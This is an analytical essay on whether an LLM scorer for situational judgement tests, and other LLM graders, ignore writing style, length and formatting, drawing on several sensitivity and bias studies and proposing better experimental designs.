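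The scorer gave 4.6 to both the original sample answer about Kendra and Alex, which was at reading grade 11.7, and a rewritten version at grade 2.5. In the rewrite, "Kendra's focus on deadlines and Alex's concern about trust are both valid" became "Kendra cares about finish dates. Alex worries about trust. Both are right." About half of the fall in reading grade came from shorter sentences and half from shorter words.

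Across all 545 answers, the marks were less stable than in this example.

| Average reading grade | Average length in words | Words per sentence | Average mark | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 42.3 | 10.4 | 2.89 | −0.19 |
| 4.7 | 47.1 | 12.9 | 3.00 | −0.09 |
| 6.5 | 48.9 | 15.6 | 3.05 | −0.05 |
| 7.6 | 48.2 | 16.8 | 3.10 | −0.01 |
| 8.6 | 47.7 | 17.8 | 3.08 | −0.02 |
| 10.5 (originals) | 54.0 | 21.7 | 3.11 | |
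| 13.2 | 48.9 | 20.9 | 3.22 | 0.10 |

Walsh and Ivan emphasise that sets of answers up to about six grade levels apart got similar marks, and they give two examples, with d values of 0.09 and 0.11. Both comparisons are fair, but they cover only part of the range. From the simplest rewrites to the most elaborate, the average mark rises by 0.33 points (a d of about 0.29), and it rises at almost every step. A single difference of 0.1 could be drift, as the spelling results suggest, but drift is unlikely to follow reading level so closely.

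Some of the trend may come from lost content. The simplest rewrites were on average 12 words shorter than the originals and probably left out a few reasons, though the simple version of the sample answer was six words longer. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the rewrites at grades 6.5 and 13.2 both averaged 48.9 words, and the grade 13.2 set still scored 0.17 points higher.

Two texts of the same length can still differ in meaning. In the sample answer, the original proposes "a rough timeline", while the rewrite proposes "a simple plan with dates", which no longer implies that the dates are open to discussion. The rewrite makes up for this by saying that the team will change the plan together, but other rewrites may have lost such details entirely. The elaborate versions could also have gained details if GPT-5 mini made a vague remark more specific. Walsh and Ivan don't report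 asking people to check whether the rewrites kept the meaning. The upward trend could therefore reflect changes in meaning, a preference for sophisticated prose, or both.

If the scorer has such a preference, its practical effect would depend on how much real students' writing differs. Most pairs of students are probably less than ten grades apart, so the plainer writer would usually lose well under 0.33 points. But the loss would recur on every question, and the skill-area averages that the company reports vary less between students than single marks do. A loss of 0.2 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.17 for single marks, but it would be a third of a standard deviation if students' averages had a standard deviation of 0.6.

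### Why a low reading grade isn't the same as bad writing

Walsh and Ivan describe the Flesch–Kincaid grade as an imperfect measure of writing sophistication. It is even less suitable as a measure of writing quality, because the formula only counts words, sentences and syllables, so it doesn't measure whether the words are spelt correctly or the sentences make sense together.

The invented answer in broken English comes out at about grade 5. If commas replaced its full stops, all 58 words would form one sentence and the grade would rise to about 23. Nearly everyone would call the second version worse, but the formula rates it as far more advanced. Answers to a situational judgement test (SJT) are especially prone to this because they are so short. The Navy's passages averaged 170 words, while the original SJT answers averaged 54 words in fewer than three sentences, so one missing full stop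 can change the grade a great deal.

Even for well-edited text, the formula is a rough guide to what people find hard to read. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared it with human judgements of reading level in five collections of English texts and found rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.58 in size. People's reasons for some of these judgements showed that they also considered a text's examples, analogies and level of detail.

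GPT-5 mini's simple version of the sample answer is good plain English, with short, correct sentences that each follow from the one before. Many editors would prefer it to the original. If a scorer gives both versions the same mark, we learn that it doesn't require words like "efficiency", but not how it would mark a student whose sentences are hard to follow.

### Keeping the writing and changing the question

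In the last experiment, Walsh and Ivan kept the writing the same but shuffled the answers, so each appeared under a question it wasn't written for. In one version, the new question tested a different competency, so advice about Kendra and Alex's group project might appear under a question about ethics. In the other, the new question tested the same competency with a different scenario.

| Question paired with the answer | Average mark | Answers with the lowest possible mark |
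|---|---|---|
| The original one | 3.11 | 3.7% |
| Another on the same competency | 2.38 | 13.2% |
| One on a different competency | 1.69 | 35.0% |

This is the strongest evidence in the study that the scorer measures something other than writing. All three rows contain the same 545 texts, so a scorer that measured only writing quality would have given them the same average. But the average fell by 1.42 points when the competency changed.

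A scorer that mixed competency with writing quality would also have given lower marks to misplaced answers, so the result doesn't show that writing has no influence. Walsh and Ivan could look for that influence in the marks they already have. An answer placed under a question on a different competency has little relevant content to earn credit. If well-written misplaced answers still score higher than badly written ones, the writing is a likely reason. The researchers would need people to rate the writing in the 545 answers, but they wouldn't need to change the answers themselves.

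Walsh and Ivan also point to the gap between 1.69 and 2.38. They expected an answer to keep more of its mark when the competency stayed the same, because only questions on the same competency share features. The gap fits that explanation, but it may also be partly due to the scenarios. If questions on one competency tend to describe similar situations, a misplaced answer would be less obviously wrong.

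The 2.38 for answers to the wrong question on the same competency is also rather generous. The lowest possible mark is 1, so the originals averaged 2.11 points above the minimum. The mismatched answers kept 1.38 of those points, or about two-thirds. A student who memorised a general answer about collaboration might therefore score higher than they should. That is a fault in how the scorer judges content, and it would help fluent and clumsy writers alike.

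### Does the scorer ignore writing quality?

Walsh and Ivan's results support the claim that extra words alone don't raise the scorer's marks and that random typing errors have little effect on them, but that more elaborate prose gets somewhat higher marks, for reasons that remain unclear. This claim is narrower than their own conclusion that they have strong evidence that "writing quality and sophistication are generally ignored by our system".

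The broader claim goes beyond what they tested. They varied spelling, vocabulary, and sentence length and complexity, but no experiment deliberately made the grammar worse, and none rearranged an answer or removed the words that link its sentences.

These gaps matter because organisation seems to be the aspect of writing that human raters find hardest to ignore, and Acuity Insights tuned its LLM judges to match human assessments.

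This can be easy to test. Ravindran and Choi (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness in LLM based Automated Essay Scoring*, shuffled blocks of text within thousands of school essays, and their scorer's marks fell by an average of only 0.06 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Such a small drop is a weakness in an essay scorer, because organisation is part of good essay writing, but it would be reassuring in an SJT scorer, as long as readers could still follow the plan. Because SJT answers are so short, shuffling might do little, but an experimenter could also delete words such as "because" and "then", or move the main suggestion to the end.

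### An LLM marking an LLM's prose

Another complication in the reading-level experiment is that GPT-5 mini did the rewriting, and the scorer also runs on models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Several studies have found that LLMs favour text generated by themselves or closely related models. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine LLMs mark more than 5,000 texts that people had also rated. GPT-4o gave its own texts, and those from other GPT models, higher marks than the human ratings could explain.

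Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families choose between pairs of answers. Each family's judge supported its own family's answers more than the other judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of the effect seemed tied to familiarity, because each judge could predict text from its own family more easily.

Neither study included GPT-5 models, and the bias may be weaker in them. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports that larger models favour their own text less than smaller ones do. Rewriting by an LLM may also raise marks when that LLM and the scorer come from different model families. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), the more an LLM had polished a human-written research paper, the higher LLM reviewers scored it.

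If the scorer gives higher marks to GPT-5 mini's prose, all six sets of rewrites got a bonus that the students' own answers didn't. The comparison between the simplest rewrites and the originals would then understate how much writing simply lowers a mark. A plain answer by a student would lose more than the 0.22 points in the table, because an LLM wouldn't have rewritten it.

A straight line fitted to the published averages for the six rewritten sets gives a rough check. It predicts a mark of 3.15 at grade 10.5, the level of the originals, which averaged 3.11. So the rewrites don't appear to have had much of an advantage overall. But they were shorter than the originals, and any content they lost could have lowered their marks and hidden a bonus. Having people or another company's model do some of the rewriting would test this more directly.

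### Whose writing was it?

Of the 318 students, 255 (80 per cent) described their English as native or functionally native, 44 described it as advanced, and only 19 chose another category. The edits therefore started mostly from fluent prose. A simplified fluent answer is quite different from a struggling writer's answer, which may use short words but also has missing articles, unusual phrasing and sentences that change direction halfway.

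The sample also can't show much about how the scorer treats less proficient writers, because it includes only 19 of them. Students gave fewer than two answers each on average, so these 19 probably contributed about 30. Comparing the scorer's marks with human marks for a few hundred such answers would usefully supplement the experiments with artificial edits, although the human raters might themselves be biased against clumsy English.

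Walsh and Ivan disclose that they work for the test's publisher. They also published the least convenient result, the gain from a rehearsed phrase, and discussed it at some length. The company's interest shows more in how they interpret the results. A more sceptical team might not have called a fall in marks after duplication a success, or described the reading-level results in steps of six grades instead of across the full ten.

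### What the averages leave out

Walsh and Ivan appear to have calculated their effect sizes by dividing the change in the average mark by the average of the two sets' standard deviations, a version Lakens calls d_av. At the highest error rate, with half the characters altered, the average mark fell from 3.11 to 1.70, a drop of 1.41. The standard deviations were 1.17 for the original responses and 1.01 for the altered ones, which average 1.09. Dividing 1.41 by 1.09 gives 1.29, and rounding could explain the difference from the published value of 1.28. Dividing by the originals' standard deviation alone would give 1.21.

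Dividing by the spread of the individual changes would give the same figures only if the changes in every test varied by more than a point, about as much as the marks themselves. That much variation would be alarming for an edit as light as adding one sentence, so d_av is the more likely explanation.

Most of the confidence intervals are about 0.17 wide, whether the edit added a sentence or garbled a third of the letters. But an interval for a d of this kind should narrow as the correlation between the two sets of marks rises. A width of 0.17 is right for a correlation of 0.5, but at 0.9 the interval would be less than half as wide. If light edits left the correlation at 0.9, some of the small effects that look compatible with zero are probably real, including the fall of 0.11 points at grade 4.7. The puzzling rise after 10 per cent of characters were changed would also be harder to attribute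 to chance.

The correlations would also show how much individual answers moved, which Walsh and Ivan don't report. An average fall of 0.29 after duplication could mean that every answer lost 0.29 points, or that a quarter of them lost more than a point and the rest lost nothing. Ravindran and Choi do report this for their essay scorer. Duplication raised its marks by 0.93 on average with a standard deviation of only 0.3, so almost every essay gained. Essays with middling original marks gained about a point, while those with the highest gained only 0.27.

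Walsh and Ivan could easily produce the same breakdown, because they drew their sample from ten bands of marks. It would be useful because an average can hide larger changes in individual marks. The rewrites at grade 6.5 scored just 0.06 points below the originals on average, but if the two sets of marks correlated at 0.95 and the changes followed a bell curve, about one answer in nine would have lost at least half a point. At a correlation of 0.8, more than one in four would have. Some of those losses would come from random variation in the scorer, and scoring the unaltered answers twice would show how many.

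## Do other LLM graders ignore writing style?

Walsh and Ivan's SJT scorer gave fairly steady marks when only the writing changed. Two other LLM graders did not, although their prompt told them to disregard style.

Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 good answers, 20 each to mathematics questions, Python programming tasks and essay prompts on social issues. They then rewrote each answer in three ways, producing 180 altered answers. One version had mistakes in grammar, spelling and punctuation. Another used casual language, such as "u gotta subtract 5 from both sides". The third imitated the phrasing of non-native speakers, as in "2x is becoming 8".

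Two open-weight LLMs, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B, marked the originals and the rewrites from 1 to 10. Although the prompt told them not to penalise grammar, spelling, punctuation, writing style, informal language or non-standard English, both models did so on the essays.

| Change to the essays | Llama: points lost | Llama: share of scale | Qwen: points lost | Qwen: share of scale |
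|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual language | 1.90 | 21% | 1.20 | 13% |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 15% | 0.90 | 10% |
| Grammar and spelling mistakes | 0.60 | 7% | 0.30 | 3% |

(A scale from 1 to 10 covers nine points, so a loss of 1.90 is 21 per cent of it.)

All six losses were statistically significant. Only one of the twelve comparisons in mathematics and programming was significant, with Qwen taking 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing.

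The mathematics marks hardly moved, perhaps because a grader can check that x = 4 whatever words surround it. But both models gave nearly full marks to most of the mathematics answers, which left little room for any bias to show, and their marks had essentially no correlation with the researchers' own. Unlike these mathematics problems, an SJT item has no single right answer to check, so grading it is more like grading an essay.

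### How much the essay result shows

Twenty essays are enough to detect losses this large, but the researchers wrote the essays themselves and judged that every answer in the study deserved at least 7 out of 10. The experiment therefore doesn't test weak answers, which have fewer points to lose. Both models date from 2024.

Style is often part of what an essay is supposed to demonstrate, but this prompt ruled out lower marks for slang, and the models still took marks off. They may have had little else to judge by, because the top mark was for a perfectly correct and complete answer. That standard is clear for an equation but vague for an argument about social policy.

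The rewrites may also have changed the content. Jadhav and colleagues aimed to keep it the same, but they don't report asking anyone else to check. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, where they automatically edited short science answers and had Qwen 2.5 72B grade them. Paraphrasing made little difference to the model's agreement with the human grades. Typing errors and filler words lowered it, and swapping words for synonyms lowered it most. In two wrongly rejected answers that the researchers examined, the new words had changed the meaning or broken the grammar.

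Jadhav and colleagues conclude that instructions in the prompt failed to prevent bias, and that the bias is probably too deep in the models for prompts to fix. Their results support only the first conclusion, because they never ran the same test without the instructions. The instructions could have made the penalties much smaller. Jansen's test of a warning about spelling did include a group without the warning.

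### Why a d of 4.25 is misleading here

Jadhav and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 4.25 for casual essays marked by Llama, which isn't directly comparable with the 0.19 for the simplest rewrites of SJT answers. The essay study's p-values show that the 4.25 is relative to the spread of the individual losses in marks, while the 0.19 is relative to the spread of the marks themselves.

That spread was only 0.45 points. Since the models gave whole-number marks, an average loss of 1.90 with so little variation means at least 16 of the 20 essays lost exactly two points. The 4.25 mostly reflects how uniform the penalty was.

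Score drops can be compared more fairly as percentages of each scale's range. The simplest rewrites lowered the scores of SJT answers by 0.22 points on a scale with a range of four points, or 5.5 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for the casual essays. That difference is still large, but much smaller than the 22 to 1 ratio between the two values of d.

### Do LLM graders reward length?

Unlike older scorers such as e-rater, LLM graders not trained on human marks seem at first sight to give length less weight than people do. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) examined this in ASAP 2.0, a public collection of essays by American students in grades 6 to 10. Human marks had a correlation of 0.71 with essay length, compared with only 0.47 for marks from Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers suggest that the model followed the rubric more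 strictly and avoided the human tendency to confuse length with quality.

Rangel and Davalos (2026), in *Close in Order, Off in Scale*, found the same pattern when 18 downloadable models marked 1,000 of these essays. Marks correlated with essay length at 0.73 for the human raters and 0.42 for the median model. On the six-point scale, the median model scored the shortest fifth of essays 0.52 points higher than the human raters did and the longest fifth 0.78 points lower.

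Random error could produce much of this. If a grader copied the human marks but added enough noise that its marks correlated with theirs at 0.53, the median in Rangel and Davalos's study, its marks would correlate with length at 0.53 × 0.73, or 0.39, even though it did not take length into account. The actual figure of 0.42 is slightly higher. The models also gave 97 per cent of their marks between 2 and 4, the middle of the scale, which would raise the marks of weak essays and lower those of strong ones. In this collection, weak essays tend to be short and strong ones long.

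In ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English, Kucia and colleagues found that Llama's marks correlated more strongly with length than the human marks did, at 0.33 against 0.18. Random error would have weakened the correlation, so Llama must have responded more than the raters to length or to something associated with it. In a third collection, DREsS, the two correlations were almost equal, at 0.39 for Llama and 0.37 for the raters. How Llama compares with human raters evidently depends on the essays, the rubric and how much the raters reward length.

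Neither study experimentally lengthened essays, so the padding experiments on the SJT scorer are more direct evidence.

Developers may still be tempted to put length back in because it improves agreement with human raters. Rangel and Davalos used 100 human-marked essays to convert various measures into marks, then tested the results on the remaining essays. Length alone reached a weighted kappa of 0.69 with the human raters, while the average of the three best LLMs reached 0.62. Combining the LLMs with length gave 0.76, about the same as the agreement between human raters. They advise against using length for consequential decisions because this partly reproduces the raters' own reliance on length.

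### Can LLM graders separate ideas from language?

LLM graders can be much stricter than people about language. Kucia and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B to mark the English learners' essays on six qualities, giving it only the name of each quality. On a scale from 1 to 5, its grammar marks were about a point lower than the human ones, while its cohesion marks were only 0.12 lower. Strictness about grammar doesn't harm an SJT score if it affects only the grammar mark, but weak writers lose credit for good plans if it also lowers the marks for their ideas through the halo effect.

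An accurate grader's marks for grammar and argument will correlate, because people who write grammatically often argue well too. To measure the halo effect, researchers therefore estimate the mark they would expect from the essay's overall quality, the grader's strictness and how hard it is to do well on grammar or argument, then subtract it from the actual mark. They measure halo as the correlation between the differences for grammar and those for argument. Suppose an essay is expected to get 3 for both, and a grader gives it 4 for both. One essay like this is weak evidence, but if both marks tend to differ from the expected ones in the same direction across many essays, a general impression is probably affecting them.

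*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied this method to 12 LLM graders, using 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam and 1,400 English essays by American students. When 11 of the LLMs marked two sets of the English essays on the same qualities as trained human raters, they showed less halo on average than the humans. An earlier comparison had pointed the other way, with an average of 0.26 for the LLMs and 0.15 for the humans, but the LLM figure came from the Brazilian essays and the human figure from the English ones, which had a different rubric.

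| English essays | Halo in LLM graders (median) | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No LLM showed more halo than the more affected human rater on either set. Sunkavalli still considers the question unresolved, partly because the measure is so sensitive to how researchers calculate it. When the analysis left out the LLMs, the same human raters had values between 0.00 and 0.26. The second comparison was also unplanned, and might never have happened if the first had favoured the LLMs.

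The study therefore gives no credible evidence that LLM graders show more halo than trained people. That is only modest reassurance for an SJT, since human halo can be large enough to matter, as it was among Jansen's trainee teachers. A high value on the measure also doesn't show whether language affects marks for ideas or the reverse.

Sunkavalli reduced the problem by using a separate request for each of the five qualities. When six of the cheaper LLMs marked 125 of the Brazilian essays again this way, the median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. This supports Acuity Insights' decision to use a separate judge for each feature, though clumsy sentences can still affect each judge's score.

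An LLM grader can agree closely with human raters on a named quality without distinguishing it from the other qualities. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, used 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English, that trained raters had marked on ten qualities and overall. They asked GPT-4.1 for a mark on each quality and, separately, for an overall mark. The table shows how well the two kinds of mark predicted the human marks for three of the qualities.

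| Human marks for | Correlation with GPT-4.1's mark for that quality | Correlation with GPT-4.1's overall mark |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of language | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Logicality | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.34 | 0.91 |

GPT-4.1's overall marks predicted the human marks for logicality better than its logicality marks did. This is possible because the human marks for different qualities put the essays in almost the same order. The raters' combined overall marks correlated at 0.98 with their combined marks for logicality. Individual human raters showed the same pattern, but more weakly. Their overall marks correlated at 0.76 with the reference marks for logicality, and their logicality marks correlated at 0.72. Similarly, an LLM's "collaboration" mark that correlates well with human marks could be measuring how good the answer seems in general.

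Bannò and colleagues suggest comparing each learner's scores with that learner's own average. In their test, a grader flags the qualities that are unusually weak in an essay relative to its writer's average, and is scored on how many of its flags are correct and how many of the real weaknesses it finds. Random guessing scores about 12 out of 100. GPT-4.1 scored 45 for spotting weak logic, against 24 for a single human rater, so it must pick up something about logic beyond general proficiency. Over all ten qualities, GPT-4.1 scored 34 and the human rater 31, so neither comes close to cleanly separating individual qualities from general proficiency.

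Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, looked for this separation inside 25 small language models as they marked answers from a Taiwanese English test. They had another LLM make good answers worse in one respect at a time, such as grammar or vocabulary, and recorded how each model's internal activity changed. In longer answers, the different faults produced partly distinct patterns. But when the researchers artificially shifted the activity along one of these patterns, the choice of pattern made little difference to the score. For an answer with damaged grammar, strengthening the grammar pattern moved the score only about 2 per cent more than strengthening an unrelated one.

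In the shortest task, where answers averaged 47 words, about the length of SJT answers, grammar and vocabulary didn't have distinct patterns. However, the largest of these models had about 10 billion parameters, and none had been trained to follow instructions, so commercial graders may behave differently.

### Newer models, and answers written by AI

Few studies test whether writing style affects the newest models' grades. Rangel and Davalos tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, which reached weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.73 with human raters. Because they used only 50 essays, the first kappa could plausibly be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.85. Neither they nor Sunkavalli, whose graders included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, edited the essays. The SJT scorer, which runs on GPT-5 models, is the most recent grader discussed here that researchers tested with edited writing.

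Findings from an older version of a model may not apply to a newer one. When Sunkavalli replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6, the average mark for the Brazilian essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. The newer version marked the same essays more strictly, but this doesn't show whether style affected its marks differently.

More recent evidence on style comes from LLMs that judge answers by other AI systems, usually by choosing the better of two. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five LLMs on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. On a subset of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73 to 97 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two human judges. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human figure. Preferences about length varied more.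 When one answer was a padded version of the other, Llama 3.3 and two Gemini models tended to choose the longer one, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the preference for formatting in some models but didn't remove it. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), similarly reports that the preference for length has been partly corrected in modern models, while formatting can still dominate their judgements. Casper accepts bullet points, so a scorer for a similar test should also be checked for a preference for formatting.

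### Why the results differ

The effect of style depends on the model. With the same essays and prompt, Llama deducted over 50% more than Qwen for casual language, and Soumik's judges differed even in whether they favored longer text. The GPT-5 models behind the SJT scorer may be better at ignoring style than two models from 2024.

The design of the scorer may matter as much. Jadhav and colleagues asked for one mark for the whole answer, which a general impression can easily influence. The SJT scorer uses narrower questions, such as whether the answer takes Alex's worry seriously. Slang can make an answer seem worse overall, but it is less likely to change a judge's response to a question like that. Sunkavalli's results with separate requests are consistent with this, although they concern halo in general, not slang.

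The contrast between essays and mathematics suggests that how much writing style affects a grader also depends on what the test measures. An SJT has elements of both. A grader can fairly easily check whether a plan lets the group choose its own tasks, but deciding whether a justification is compelling is as open to judgment as anything in an essay.

The type of change may explain more of the disagreement than any of these. Both models in the essay study penalised casual language most, non-native phrasing next and mistakes in grammar and spelling least. These mistakes are closest to what Walsh and Ivan tested, and they lowered scores by 3 to 7 per cent of the scale. The simplest rewrites of SJT answers lowered scores by 5.5 per cent, and the mildest garbling of letters by about 1 per cent. The two studies therefore found fairly similar effects where their edits were most alike.

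The heaviest penalties were for casual language and non-native phrasing, which Walsh and Ivan didn't test. Plenty of students would write "Kendra's gotta chill and let everyone pick their bit", and we can't tell from the experiments on the SJT scorer what mark that would get. Researchers could find out by rewriting real SJT answers in these two styles and scoring them twice with the same GPT-5 model, once through the full scorer and once with a prompt that asks for a single mark. If only the single mark fell, the full scorer's design would explain why style doesn't lower its marks, but if neither fell, the newer model would be the likelier explanation.

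## What can a sensitivity analysis prove, and what other evidence is needed?

In a sensitivity analysis, an experimenter changes one property of a set of answers and checks whether the scores change. For an SJT, scores should stay the same when only the writing changes. But a scorer that gave every answer a 3 would also pass that test, because it ignores everything in the answers, including spelling and vocabulary. To show that a scorer measures collaboration, the experimenter also has to vary how much collaboration the answers show, while keeping the writing the same, and find that the scores change.

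Walsh and Ivan's off-topic test, which kept the texts and swapped the questions, rules out a scorer that gives everyone a 3. But because it only compares relevant answers with irrelevant ones, it doesn't show whether the scorer can separate good advice to Kendra and Alex from bad advice, as a mark from 1 to 5 is supposed to do.

### Changing the ideas and keeping the writing

The experiment therefore needs two arms, one that changes the writing and one that changes the competency. For the second arm, the invented answer in broken English could become:

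> Kendra shoud make the plan herslef. She can bring her shedule and it is final, and evrybody do what part she give and not ask for other date. Alex is wrong, group will trust if somebody lead them. And Kendra right, time is short. So meeting is 20 minute, she tell them the plan and then stop talking.

This answer has 58 words, five sentences and four misspellings, like the original, but the group no longer has any say. Rewriting both answers in fluent English brings the total to four versions. The table shows the marks that four imaginary scorers would give them.

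| Version | Competency only | Writing only | Equal mix | Always 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative, fluent | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Collaborative, clumsy | 4.5 | 2 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Imposed, fluent | 2 | 4.5 | 3.25 | 3 |
| Imposed, clumsy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only the first scorer has the right pattern, because its scores stay the same when the writing changes and drop by 2.5 points when the plan gets worse. The mixed scorer's scores change by 1.25 points in both arms, so it would pass a study that changed only the ideas. The scorer that always gives 3 would pass a study that changed only the writing.

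Comparing all four versions also shows whether the effect of writing depends on the quality of the ideas. A scorer might give both imposed plans a 2, but give the fluent collaborative plan a 4.5 and the clumsy one a 3.5. The average effect of writing would be only half a point, but students with good ideas would lose a full point for clumsy writing.

The two effects are harder to compare than they appear in the table, because the edits differ in size. Changing a shared plan into an imposed one is close to the largest change in content that this question allows, while correcting four misspellings is a modest change in writing. Most real students' ideas differ less than the ideas in those two versions. Even if the first edit changed the score ten times as much as the second, a good part of the score differences between real students could still come from their writing. To compare the edits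 fairly, the experimenter could have people rate the ideas and the writing in each version, then compare each change in rating with how much those ratings usually vary among students.

The second arm should also include small changes, such as whether the group can alter Kendra's schedule or only approve it. Incidental differences should vary between pairs. The imposed plan above is ruder to Alex than the original, so a scorer that measured politeness would pass on this pair. Other pairs could keep the tone friendly and remove only the group's choice.

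### When the average hides individual changes

Suppose correcting the grammar raises half of the marks by 0.5 and lowers the other half by 0.5. The average change is zero, even though every mark changed. The standard deviation of the changes (0.5 here) would reveal the problem, as would a count of the answers whose marks changed by at least 0.5.

Some of that movement may come from the scorer's own inconsistency rather than the edit. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, tested whether two LLMs repeated their scores when set to be as predictable as possible. A fine-tuned Llama model did so perfectly, but GPT-4 did not. Scoring the unedited answers twice measures this inconsistency. If the two runs differ with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the edited answers differ from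 the originals with a standard deviation of 0.5, the edit itself accounts for √(0.5² − 0.2²), or about 0.46, which is most of the movement.

The effect of score changes on students depends on how the changes are distributed among them. If each answer is independently and equally likely to gain or lose half a point, a student's average over 30 questions will typically move by only 0.5/√30, or about 0.09. If the same students gain or lose half a point on every answer, their averages will move by the full half point. This second pattern is the dangerous one, so the experimenter should rescore several answers from each student and check whether their marks move together. Walsh and Ivan's sample, with fewer than two answers per student, was not designed for this check.

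### How small a change is small enough?

A change that is not statistically significant may still be large, especially in a small study. With 545 answers, Walsh and Ivan's 95 per cent confidence intervals extend about 0.085 standard deviations on either side of the estimated effect. With 50 answers, similar data would give intervals extending about 0.28 on either side. Even if a study of that size estimated an effect of zero, its interval would include a penalty of a quarter of a standard deviation.

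A better method is to decide beforehand how large an effect would be tolerable and then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. With a margin of ±0.2, Walsh and Ivan's result for restating the scenario (−0.08 to 0.09) passes. Their result for the simplest rewrites (−0.27 to −0.10) fails because a penalty above 0.2 remains plausible. The penalty may still be smaller than that, since most of the interval is inside the margin. The result for the most elaborate rewrites (0.02 to 0.19) passes even though the effect is statistically significant. The scorer probably responds to them, but by less than the margin.

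(Statisticians who test for equivalence at the usual 5 per cent level use a 90 per cent interval, which is narrower. A 95 per cent interval is therefore a slightly stricter requirement.)

The team has to set the margin before it sees the interval, because afterwards it can always choose a margin wide enough to contain the interval. The margin should also reflect how the scorer's error would affect students. Suppose a programme admits everyone above a certain score, and 20 per cent of a group of students with weak English deserve to be above it. If the group's scores are normally distributed and the scorer takes 0.2 standard deviations off each of them, only about 15 per cent will get in. An effect that is small by Cohen's convention would shut out about a quarter of those who should have been admitted. The same margin might be reasonable for a test that only gives students feedback.

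Penalties that are each within the margin for a single edit can also add up to a larger penalty than intended. Someone who is new to English will often misspell words, use simple vocabulary and leave out the links between sentences, all in the same answer. Three penalties of 0.1 would each fall within a margin of 0.2, but could total 0.3. The experiment should therefore include answers with all of these weaknesses at once.

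### Do the edits resemble real writing?

Every conclusion so far depends on the edits changing only the writing and resembling real mistakes. The LLM rewrites and random letters described earlier may not meet both conditions.

An experimenter could get more realistic prose by giving people with different levels of English the same notes and asking them to write an answer from them. The notes could be that Kendra offers a draft, everyone chooses a part and the meeting lasts 20 minutes. The mistakes would be genuine, and the experimenter would know what each answer was supposed to contain. Some writers would leave points out, so someone would need to check the answers against the notes.

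Another way is to begin with real answers by weak writers and have an editor correct them. That avoids inventing mistakes, but the editor has to choose a meaning for any ambiguous sentence and may improve the plan in doing so. Asking specific questions about both versions, such as "Who decides on the dates?", would catch many of these changes. Asking raters whether the ideas are equally good would be less reliable, because the mistakes could sway them.

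### Comparing answers that nobody has edited

Developers can also look for signs of writing quality's influence in ordinary scores, without artificially editing answers. A partial correlation estimates how closely two things are related when a third is held constant. Here, it estimates whether better-written answers score higher among answers that human raters consider equally good. This avoids part of the problem with simple correlations described in the first section.

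Suppose the scorer correlates at 0.70 with human marks for competency and at 0.55 with ratings of writing quality, while the human marks correlate with writing at 0.35. The partial correlation between the scorer and writing is:

(0.55 − 0.70 × 0.35) / √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.35²)) = 0.305 / 0.669 = 0.46

The subtraction removes the part of the 0.55 that the human marks can explain. The remainder is substantial and looks like evidence that the scorer rewards writing proficiency.

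But human marks contain errors, so holding them constant doesn't hold competency constant. Among answers with the same human mark, some are better than the mark suggests, and these will tend to be better written. Even a perfect scorer would rate them higher. In the first section's example of four imaginary scorers, competency correlated at 0.60 with writing and at 0.84 with human marks. The scorer that measures only competency therefore has a partial correlation with writing of 0.38. The noisy competency scorer has 0.28, and the equal mix of competency and writing has 0.90. The partial correlation separates the biased scorer from the fair ones, but it isn't zero for the fair ones.

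If developers know how reliable the human marks are, they can correct for this by dividing both correlations that involve those marks by 0.84. The noisy scorer's partial correlation then falls to zero, as it should. In the worked example, the same correction only reduces 0.46 to 0.40, so most of the apparent effect remains. Averaging the marks of several raters would also help. Neither remedy works if the raters also reward good writing, because holding their marks constant then removes some of the effect the developer is looking for.

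Casabianca and colleagues use partial correlations to compare two scorers on 246 TOEFL essays. Human marks correlated at 0.67 with e-rater and at 0.61 with GPT-4. The e-rater correlation fell to 0.48 with GPT-4's marks held constant, and the GPT-4 correlation fell to 0.32 with e-rater's marks held constant. Each scorer therefore accounted for some variation in the human marks that the other did not. In a writing test, either contribution could be relevant. In an SJT, a developer who added e-rater and found that agreement with the human raters improved would have reason to worry about what those raters were rewarding.

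### Does length explain the disagreements?

Another approach looks at the answers on which the scorer and the human raters disagree. The developer subtracts the human mark from the scorer's mark and uses regression to see whether the difference grows with the length of the answer, as it will if the scorer is too generous to long answers.

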